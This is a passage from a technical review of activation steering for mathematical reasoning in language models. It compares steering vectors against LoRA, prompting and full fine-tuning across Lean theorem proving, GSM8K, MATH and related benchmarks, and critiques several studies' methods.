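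The control also shows that this kind of edit can do real harm, which makes it more notable that the steering vector did no net harm.

The first two scores in StepProver's row probably share a budget that the third doesn't. The random-vector score is 7.9 points below the unsteered 48.2%, much like the drops for the other two models. If the random vector had been given 256 attempts, the right comparison would be with 59.4% or 65.9%, and the drop would be 19 to 26 points.

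### Steering against LoRA

The steering paper also tests fine-tuning. Kirtania and Iyer trained InternLM2 with LoRA on the prompts that contained thoughts and measured its miniF2F score after each epoch. In the June version, LoRA at rank 8 did worse than steering. The October version adds rank 32, which did better.

Both versions give the scores for each epoch only as points on a graph. The text gives only the order, with rank 32 first, steering second and rank 8 third. The size of rank 32's lead matters because a lead of two theorems would make the two methods practically equal, while a lead of ten would put LoRA ahead of everything in Lean-STaR.

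Kirtania and Iyer attribute LoRA's poor result at rank 8 to limited capacity, but that explanation is doubtful. Even at rank 8, LoRA trains 16 times as many numbers for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix as a steering vector of length 4,096 contains. The count isn't decisive because the two methods edit the model differently. Still, if one constant vector can help the model prove nine more theorems, a shortage of trainable numbers is unlikely to explain LoRA's poor result.

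The learning rate is a more likely cause, since it was probably too low for LoRA. At a low learning rate, rank 32 can learn faster just because it trains more weights, and rank 8 might have caught up with larger updates or more epochs. Scaling doesn't explain the difference, because LoRA multiplies its update by the scale factor divided by the rank, and this ratio was 2 in both runs (16/8 and 64/32).

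The LoRA test also used little data. Its prompts came from the sample of proof steps used to compute the steering vector, far fewer than Lean-STaR was trained on. Leang and colleagues later built a much stronger prover with LoRA and far more data. The LoRA test shows only that steering beat one lightly tuned fine-tuning run and lost to another on a small dataset, which favoured steering because it needs little data.

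### Replications and newer provers

No independent group seems to have repeated the theorem-proving experiment. The nearest follow-up is *IndiMathBench* (Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 312 Lean theorems from Indian mathematics olympiads. It describes steering as improving proof success and producing near misses, but it isn't independent, because Kirtania worked on both projects.

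No one appears to have steered the provers that came after StepProver either, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2. Steering would probably help these models less. It made older models write out their reasoning and state more intermediate results with `have`, but newer provers learn similar behavior through reinforcement learning. Kimina-Prover learns to reason at length, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learns to split a theorem into subgoals. A vector for reasoning in words first would add little to a model that already does so every time. A vector for some other feature, such as checking a plan before starting, might still help.

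A new test would need a harder benchmark than miniF2F, on which the best systems have almost no room left to improve. IndiMathBench would be a reasonable choice. Biyani and colleagues had a second annotator recheck every statement, and 98 of the problems are in geometry, which other Lean benchmarks mostly lack. They also warn that miniF2F and PutnamBench increasingly appear in training data. This could distort a comparison between steering and fine-tuning, because a model already trained on a proof may need only slight steering to reproduce it, and part of the gain from steering would then come from recall.

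## Steering on mathematics problems written in ordinary language

When proving theorems, a user can combine steered and unsteered attempts because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Ordinary-language benchmarks have no such filter, and the model usually gives one answer per question, so accuracy falls whenever steering turns a right answer into a wrong one. But the comparison is simpler because there is no search procedure, and some test sets are larger. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

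A simpler alternative to steering is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which doesn't require choosing a layer or a strength. Many reasoning vectors come from contrasting prompts with and without such a request, so a useful vector should help more than the request does.

### A separate vector for each problem

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, compute a new steering vector for each problem. They ran Llama 3 8B on each training question with and without the step-by-step request, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the last token after layer 16 of 32. They then grouped the differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and kept each group's average as a prototype. The GSM8K questions gave nine prototypes.

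For a new problem with hidden state h, the steering vector is the sum of h's projections onto the prototypes μ₁, μ₂ and so on:

s(h) = Σⱼ [(h·μⱼ) / (μⱼ·μⱼ)] μⱼ

For example, if the prototypes are the two pair differences from the earlier three-dimensional example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), then the state (2, 1, 3) has projections (2, 0, 0) and (0.8, 1.6, 0) onto them. Their sum is s = (2.8, 1.6, 0). The method adds αs to the hidden state once, at the start of the answer.

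Kayan and Zhang tested three prompts on GSM8K and on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems:

| Benchmark and prompt | No steering | Difference of means | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, neutral | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| GSM8K, "think step by step" | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| GSM8K, "answer immediately" | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| AQuA-RAT, neutral | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, "think step by step" | 49% | 50% | 53% |
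| AQuA-RAT, "answer immediately" | 29% | 30% | 31% |

In this study, steering improved GSM8K scores more than asking the model to reason step by step. The model scored seven points higher with the neutral prompt and prototype steering than with the step-by-step prompt and no steering, a difference of about 92 questions. The step-by-step request added only three points, probably because the model already wrote out its working. Its answers averaged 155 tokens with the neutral prompt and 182 with the step-by-step prompt.

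It is less clear that the gain comes from fitting the vector to the problem. The prototypes are only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so nine projections onto them add up to roughly nine times a single projection. The method therefore mostly makes a larger edit along the average direction. Kayan and Zhang argue that the size of the edit doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy stayed the same when they rescaled the prototypes to length 1. But the formula divides by the prototype's squared length, so rescaling a prototype doesn't change its projection and could not have changed accuracy. A better control would be the difference-of-means vector with its strength tuned separately.

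The prototypes come from training questions, but Kayan and Zhang do not name a held-out set for choosing the steering strength, α. Their text gives α = 1 throughout, while an appendix table lists 7 for AQuA-RAT with the neutral prompt and 10 for both benchmarks with "answer immediately". How they chose α matters most for AQuA-RAT, where a four-point lead is about ten of the 254 test questions.

The "answer immediately" result is the most interesting. GSM8K accuracy nearly doubled even though answers stayed about seven tokens long, so the vector may improve what the model computes before it writes anything. Testing a random vector of the same magnitude would have been a useful check.

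Outside mathematics, the results are mixed. With the neutral prompt, the difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy on a test of working out when events happened from 57.0% to 50.5%, while the prototypes raised it to 58.5%. Llama 3 70B gained 6.2 points on physics questions, which is one question out of 16.

### Vectors from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

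h ≈ b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the z's are the dictionary vectors, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Researchers name each feature (for example, "numeric expressions") by looking at the texts where its coefficient is large. To steer with a feature, they add its vector z to the hidden state.

The hard part is choosing a feature out of many thousands. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write two partial solutions to each of 100 problems. One described the steps in words only ("simplify each term with the same base"), and the other gave only the calculations. Li and colleagues ranked the features by how much their average coefficients differed between the two. Features for commas and sentence breaks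 have similar coefficients in both texts, so they rank low. A weakness of the method is that a feature for a kind of reasoning common to both texts would rank low too.

They also devised a version for models that have no SAE. It subtracts the average hidden state of each symbolic solution from that of its verbal counterpart, then finds the directions along which these differences are largest. These are the leading eigenvectors of AAᵀ, where the columns of A are the differences. If the differences all point roughly the same way, the first eigenvector is close to the ordinary difference of means, but its sign is arbitrary, so an experimenter has to find out by trial whether to add or subtract it.

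| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3–4 | MMLU high-school maths | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE | 60.3 → 62.7 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 24.8 → 27.0 | 30.2 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE | 88.0 → 90.7 | 51.1 → 50.6 | 51.1 → 52.2 | 60.2 → 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, SAE | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 76.3 | 78.6 → 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, no SAE | 82.7 → 85.7 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 73.0 → 78.1 | 78.6 → 83.0 |
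| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B, no SAE | 70.0 → 74.0 | 65.2 → 69.1 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 74.2 → 77.0 |

Eighteen of the 20 scores rose, one stayed the same and one fell slightly. The DeepSeek models had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-Llama gained more than the ordinary chat models on most benchmarks. On every benchmark, the version without an SAE also beat BoostStep, which looks up similar worked steps, and MathNeuro, which scales up neurons related to mathematics.

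Li and colleagues chose features and strengths using 300 GSM8K questions, then reported GSM8K scores on the same 300. If ten useless vectors each changed whether the answer was right on 30 of those questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, the best vector would show an average gain of about 2.8 points. Most of the GSM8K gains are about that size. The 100 problems used to obtain the vectors also came from MathOAI, one of the benchmarks tested. The gains on MATH and MMLU are better evidence, particularly the 4.7 and 5.2 points for DeepSeek-Llama without an SAE.

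Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected features that were much more active on reasoning traces than on other text. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For the remaining features, they had a language model write ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature was no longer active. No feature passed all the tests.

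They attribute this partly to SAE training, which penalises the total size of the coefficients. A word such as "wait" recurs in the same form across many traces, so one coefficient can represent it. The rest of the reasoning varies from trace to trace and would need many small coefficients, so the SAE tends to leave it out.

When Ma and colleagues steered with three of these features, scores on AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed the same or fell. The experiment was small, and Li and colleagues chose their features differently, by comparing two kinds of reasoning. Still, the result shows that a feature can separate reasoning from other text very well but fail to improve reasoning when used for steering.

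Vectors for mathematical concepts also have little effect. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), they worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and even there they barely changed the content of the text. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but a vector with so little effect on the text is unlikely to help the model solve problems.

### Steering or asking

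A feature that stands for a word can still be useful if that word leads the model toward a good solution. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports a similar effect in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The difference-of-means vector worked largely by making the model begin its answer with "First", and steering with one SAE feature had much the same effect as adding a guiding word to the prompt.

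Xie's method also suggests that the opening words matter most. A constant steering strength made the model repeat itself ("Since Since Since"), so Xie started at several hundred and reduced the strength to about 1 over the next eight or nine tokens. The model generated the rest with almost no steering.

Xie tuned the settings on validation questions and tested on separate ones, using GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic word problems. The SAE feature beat the difference of means, but a prompt with eight worked examples beat both vectors. Kayan and Zhang's steering beat only the bare request to think step by step, and they did not try a prompt with examples.

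Prompting has an advantage on other tasks too. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) introduces a better way of labelling SAE features, which makes them much more effective for steering. Steering with them still works less well than prompting on AxBench, where the model must work a given concept into its text. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that steering often does worse than prompting even on simple instructions. It trains a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the hidden states, with a different strength at each token. This method matches or beats prompting on personas and instruction following, but the experiments did not include mathematics.

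### A base model steered by a reasoning model

The largest gains from steering in mathematics come from a much more elaborate system. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length. It may learn new skills, such as checking a result, or the base model (the model before this training) may already have the skills and only need to learn when to use them. If the base model already has them, steering it at the right moments should close much of the gap between it and the trained model.

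Venhoff and colleagues built the system in three steps.

1. **Finding kinds of reasoning.** They averaged the reasoning model's hidden states over each sentence of its traces and trained a very small SAE on the averages. The dictionaries they chose had between 5 and 15 features, so each one had to cover a broad kind of sentence. A language model named these categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations".
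2. **Training a vector for each kind.** They ran the base model over the reasoning model's traces and marked every token that the base model would not have picked. The SAE assigned each of these places to a category. Gradient descent then adjusted one vector per category, and a small network that sets the strength, to make the reasoning model's token more probable.
3. **Combining the models.** When the system solves a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the system writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks a category, and the system adds that category's vector to the base model, which then chooses the token.

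This hybrid is meant to show what the base model could already do. It can't replace reasoning training, because it needs the trained reasoning model at every token. It also requires training of its own. For the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the first layer of the strength network alone has 786,432 weights, more than LoRA trains for a single large matrix at the ranks discussed earlier.

The main measure is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

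recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, the 500-problem subset of MATH, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid gained 20.7 points over the base model, closing about 60% of the 34.7-point gap to the reasoning model.

The nine reasoning models fall into three groups by training method. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models come from reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models come from distillation, which here means fine-tuning on traces written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

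| Reasoning model | Base, MATH500 | Hybrid, MATH500 | Reasoning model, MATH500 | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
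| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

Recovery averaged 76% for the ORZ models across these benchmarks and a further 1,000 MATH problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included; the four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The two smallest ORZ models, which improved least over their base models on MATH500, also inflate the 76% average. For the 7B and 32B models, recovery on the two sets of MATH problems was between 49% and 60%.

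An earlier version of the study reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens. That result came from the QwQ-32B pair on MATH500. In the 2026 version, the same pair recovers 14.3% on the same benchmark with 22.7% of tokens steered, so the 91% is no longer a fair summary of what the method achieves. The prompt and the way of training the vectors both changed between the versions, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

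The new figures are more trustworthy because Venhoff and colleagues chose their settings before running the benchmarks. They trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on 788 held-out questions.

They also tested the hybrid with parts removed, using ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on average over MATH500 and GSM8K. Recovery fell to between 20% and 28% when the category was chosen at random at each step. When random vectors replaced the trained ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Both the content of the vectors and the choice among them therefore matter.

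The difference in prompts is a bigger problem. Venhoff and colleagues asked the base model and the hybrid only to answer the question, but also told the reasoning models to reason step by step. They did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the base model could have closed if asked to reason. Several of the categories most used with the ORZ models, such as "Step-by-Step Planning", describe what such a request would produce. The earlier version asked both the base model and the hybrid to explain their reasoning step by step, and repeating that comparison with the new vectors would be useful.

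Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the researchers acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may instead work badly for distilled models. With R1-Distill-14B on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to restating the problem and 17% to remarks such as "Hmm, I'm a bit rusty on this". Vectors for these habits wouldn't help much with a calculation, even if the base model knew how to do it.

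### Shorter reasoning at similar accuracy

Models that already reason at length often check an answer several times after reaching it, which uses extra tokens and seldom changes the result. Steering can reduce this checking.

The steering method SEAL compares a model's hidden states in paragraphs that carry out a step with those in paragraphs that reflect or change approach. It then steers the model towards carrying out steps. According to Kayan and Zhang, this improves results on GSM8K and MATH500.

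*VERS* (Vitenko, November 2026) gets a similar direction by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other turns the description back into a hidden state. Vitenko took a single correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, the first model described the hidden state and predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the derivation simply continued, converted both the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and subtracted one from the other. The average of the 35 differences, rescaled to length 1, is the steering vector N.

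While the model reasons, VERS changes its hidden state at every paragraph break after the first 255 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. At α = 1, the setting for Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. Vitenko chose the strength and the starting point on development questions that do not appear in any test set.

The obvious rival is again a prompt, this time one that tells the model to solve the problem concisely and not to repeat itself.

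| Method | Tokens saved, GSM8K | Accuracy change, GSM8K | Tokens saved, MATH500 | Accuracy change, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 45.8% | −0.8 points | 31.3% | −3.1 points |
| Concise prompt | 34.9% | −0.1 points | 23.9% | −1.8 points |
| Difference of means | – | – | 20.1% | −1.5 points |
| Random vectors | – | – | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.4 points |

The unsteered model scored 90.3% on GSM8K and 91.2% on MATH500. VERS saves the most tokens but loses the most accuracy. On MATH500, the prompt and the difference of means each save about 14% of tokens for each point of accuracy lost, while VERS saves about 10%. On the 322 GSM8K questions hardest for the model, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same. Vitenko accepts that the prompt can be the better choice on harder questions.

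VERS outperformed SEAL, another steering method, on 400 other MATH questions. VERS at half strength saved 29.8% of tokens and lost 1.6 points of accuracy, while SEAL with tuned settings saved 18.6% and lost 1.8 points. DEER, which doesn't use steering, saved more tokens than either (37.6%) but lost more accuracy (2.9 points). It prompts the model for a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait", and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough.

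Stopping early can lower accuracy, because later reasoning can still correct an answer that looks settled. In another test, Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same trial answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Steering the rest of the reasoning instead cut its length by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval about ±3 points).

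The direction also works in larger models. Vitenko fitted a linear map from the small model's hidden states to those of three bigger Qwen3 models and tuned the steering strength for each. On the same 400 MATH questions, the converted direction reduced token use by 30% to 35% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But those models already scored about 98% or more, so the test could show little about how much reasoning ability they had lost.

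A set of 128 competition problems gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with VERS | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 points | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | −5.4 points | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | −5.6 points | 22.5% |

The savings are smaller and the losses larger than on easier problems. The same pattern appears within MATH500, where the small model lost nothing on the easiest level and 8.2 points on the hardest, probably because more of the checks are needed on hard problems. Even in the solution that supplied the steering vector, one of the doubts was justified, because the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288.

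A better method would remove only the unnecessary checks. Vitenko trained a classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model was about to start a useful check, meaning one that would correct a wrong answer. Given one break followed by a useful check and one that wasn't, the classifier scored the first higher 84% of the time. But two attempts at selective steering balanced length and accuracy no better than the fixed vector did.

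## Trained steering vectors and what a weight change can do

Most of the steering vectors described so far are averages of hidden states and were not trained to improve the model's answers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights for that purpose. So when steering does worse than fine-tuning, shifting the hidden state may be too crude an edit, or the vector may be a poor one because it wasn't trained. Training the vector helps to distinguish between these explanations.

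### A constant shift is a bias

The last step of a layer's MLP multiplies an input x by a matrix W and may add a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias. If h is the hidden state before the MLP's output joins it, then adding a steering vector s after the layer gives

h + Wx + b + s = h + Wx + (b + s)

The right-hand side is an ordinary model with a different bias. Steering with the same vector at every token is therefore a very restricted kind of fine-tuning, and the vector can be stored with the model's other parameters. Llama models have no bias at this point in the network, so b starts at zero.

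This doesn't cover every steering method. VERS adds its vector only at paragraph breaks, which a bias can't do. The projection rule from the early theorem-proving experiments is more than a bias too. It replaces v with v + (z̄ − v·u)u, which equals (I − uuᵀ)v + z̄u, where I is the identity matrix. The second term is a bias, but the first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so the size of the edit depends on the input.

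### What a weight change adds

When fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW·x, which varies with x. Suppose a layer receives x = (1, 0) for algebra problems and x = (0, 1) for problems that need induction. Suppose also that the prover would do better if the second coordinate of the output rose by 1 for algebra and fell by 1 for induction. The matrix ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) does this:

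ΔW·(1, 0) = (0, 1) and ΔW·(0, 1) = (0, −1)

This matrix has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA could learn it. A steering vector adds the same shift in both cases. The two desired shifts average to (0, 0), so the best compromise is to add nothing.

Adding the same steering vector to every hidden state can still affect inputs differently in later layers. Suppose the hidden states for an algebra problem and an induction problem are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later neuron outputs max(0, z − 1), where z is the first coordinate. Without steering, it outputs 0 for both problems. Adding (1, 0) changes the states to (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the neuron outputs 1 for the algebra problem and still outputs 0 for the induction problem. A vector can have this selective effect only where later layers already treat the two inputs differently. Training can search for such a vector, while taking the difference between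 two mean hidden states finds one only if that difference happens to point in the right direction.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely the two kinds of edit can match. The MLP in most current models computes

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For small edits, changing W_g or W_u has an effect of the same form as changing the input h. Changing W_d adds a term that an edit before the MLP doesn't supply, but an edit after it can. They therefore recommend editing the residual stream after the whole layer, which also captures what attention contributed. Most steering vectors already go there.

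Matching a weight change requires an edit that varies with the input, and most of the edits that Adila and colleagues train vary this way. These edits pass the hidden state through two thin matrices, much as LoRA does, but they still differ from weight changes. In an example from Adila and colleagues, a layer takes a number x, adds F(x) = max(0, x) to it, and writes the sum in the first of two coordinates. An input of 2 gives (4, 0) and an input of −2 gives (−2, 0).

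- **Retraining the layer's output** can copy F(x) into the second coordinate, giving (4, 2) and (−2, 0). It can't change anything for the input −2, because F is zero there.
- **A linear edit after the layer** can change both results, but it has access only to the sum. Anything it writes in the second coordinate must be in the ratio 4 to −2.

Training both together removes these limits, but the two parts tended to learn the same change until the researchers forced them to act in perpendicular directions. With that constraint, the combination beat the better of two LoRA runs on GSM8K by 0.6 and 0.5 points on two models and fell 0.7 points short on a third. The extra flexibility therefore made little difference on this benchmark.

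They also trained constant vectors, one per layer, by supervised fine-tuning on six tasks. The next table compares these vectors with the simplest edits that vary with the input, using averages over five runs. Each gap is the difference from full fine-tuning, in points.

| Model | Average gap, constant vectors | Average gap, rank-1 edits | GSM8K, constant vectors | GSM8K, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
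| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | 28.6% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | 18.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | 37.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | 39.7% | 44.0% |

Constant vectors score within a few points of full fine-tuning, and letting the shift depend on the input narrows the gap for three of the four models. At rank 8, the average gap is below one point for all four. But full fine-tuning is a weak baseline on GSM8K in this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B reaches only 44.0% with it, compared with 76.5% after reinforcement learning.

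### Training the vectors by reinforcement learning

That higher score comes from Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They added one vector after every layer and trained only those vectors. The model attempted each problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward if it gave the correct answer in the required box. Llama 3.1 8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in all. This is about 0.0016% of the model's parameters, and twice as many as a rank-8 LoRA trains for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

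The first version of the study, from May 2025, trained on GSM8K or MATH and included LoRA at rank 4. These are the scores when training and test problems came from the same benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
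| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors produce most of the gain in every row, but LoRA beats them in six of the eight, by two to six points. LoRA's ability to vary its effect with the input seems to add roughly that much here. Full training does clearly worse than the vectors only for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, and that may just be a badly tuned run. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few numbers guards against overfitting, but acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings.

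The near-zero scores before training are misleading because a base model gets no credit if it solves a problem but doesn't box the answer, or keeps writing after it. Much of the jump from 0.6% to 73.8% probably comes from the model learning how to present its answer.

For the final version they trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of harder competition problems, and averaged the results over six tests: two years of AIME, the 2023 AMC, MATH500, and two further sets called Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench. Their poster, *Think small*, gives the averages for seven models:

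| Model | Untrained | Vectors | Full training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |

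Steering vectors recover nearly all of the gain from full training in six of the seven models. The exception is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which starts with little ability on these tests and gains little from either method. The averages hide some differences, because each year's AIME set has only 30 problems but counts as much as MATH500. In a related experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.9% with the vectors and 30.0% with full training on the 2024 AIME, but 17.8% and 13.3% on the 2025 AIME.

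These results suggest that where steering edits the model is not the main reason for its weaker scores. On GSM8K, Kayan and Zhang's untrained vectors added six to ten points to Llama 3 8B, while trained vectors added 21 points to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training doesn't account for all of the difference, because the models differ slightly and the trained vectors act at every layer and token. A cleaner test would start from the difference-of-means vector at one layer, train it further, and measure the improvement.

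Nobody appears to have trained a steering vector on Lean proofs, although the proof checker could supply the reward. Training one for InternLM2-7B would show whether a trained vector can close the six-theorem gap between the steered model and the full Lean-STaR recipe.

### What a single trained layer recovers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at one layer at a time, for every layer of two models. The scores below are averages over the same six tests. In sampling, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, while in greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one. All three trained versions used sampling.

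| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, greedy | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector per layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The best single vector recovers 87% of the full gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama when the baseline is the untrained model with sampling. When the baseline uses greedy decoding instead, the shares are 81% and 65%. The researchers chose the best layer using the test problems, which inflates the result by a point or so at most, because neighbouring layers score almost as well.

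Greedy decoding alone adds about ten points to each untrained model's score, which for Llama is two-thirds of the gain from full training. So reinforcement learning works partly by making the model choose its most probable tokens more often. Several single vectors match the full set of vectors under greedy decoding but not under sampling, which suggests that one vector can steer the model towards good solutions without making it consistent enough.

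The best layers are near the middle, at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen and layer 9 of 32 in Llama. Kirtania and Iyer steered InternLM2 at much later layers, where the activations differed most. The models and tasks aren't the same, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that steering works best where the activations differ most.

A vector can also do poorly at a layer simply because a rescaling step limits its effect. In Qwen, vectors after layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, far below their neighbours. Moving the layer-24 vector just past the rescaling step at the start of the next layer raised its result to 35%.

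### How the trained vectors act

The last layer is the easiest to analyse because only the conversion into token scores follows it, so a vector there can only make some tokens more probable and others less. In Qwen, the trained vector mostly makes the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To find the number of...". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of the prompt instead of using the vector, the untrained model's score under sampling rose from 14.3% to 25.5%, compared with 29.4% with the vector. That one word therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the vector's gain under sampling. Under greedy decoding, adding the word raised the score from 24.8% to 35.5%.

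Xie's difference-of-means vector worked in much the same way, by making Gemma begin with "First". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector makes "Step" more likely, but adding that word to the prompt raises the score by only one or two points. An instruction-tuned model probably begins its answers well enough already.

The vector one layer earlier passes through a single further layer, and in Qwen it works mostly without changing which tokens attention looks at. The reason is simple arithmetic. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors vⱼ taken from the tokens so far, with weights aⱼ that add up to 1. If steering adds the same vector c to every vⱼ, the output becomes

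Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + c

so the constant shift comes out as a constant shift, whatever the weights are. The MLP and the final token scores then do the rest. A vector trained directly at the point after attention did just as well. Its effect is to favour words that continue the working, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", along with line breaks and the symbols that open a comment in Python code. Llama is less tidy, and no single attention head explains the effect there.

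The vectors trained at different layers don't all have the same effect. As a shift passes through the network, its direction changes until it is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. In Qwen, some pairs of vectors from well-separated layers work as well as the full set, while in Llama most pairs add nothing or interfere.

### Reasoning vectors made by subtracting weights

It is also possible to treat the whole effect of training as a vector and add it to another model. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, started with two versions of Qwen2.5, one fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions and the other trained on the same problems with GRPO. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct:

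new weights = instruct weights + (GRPO weights − supervised weights)

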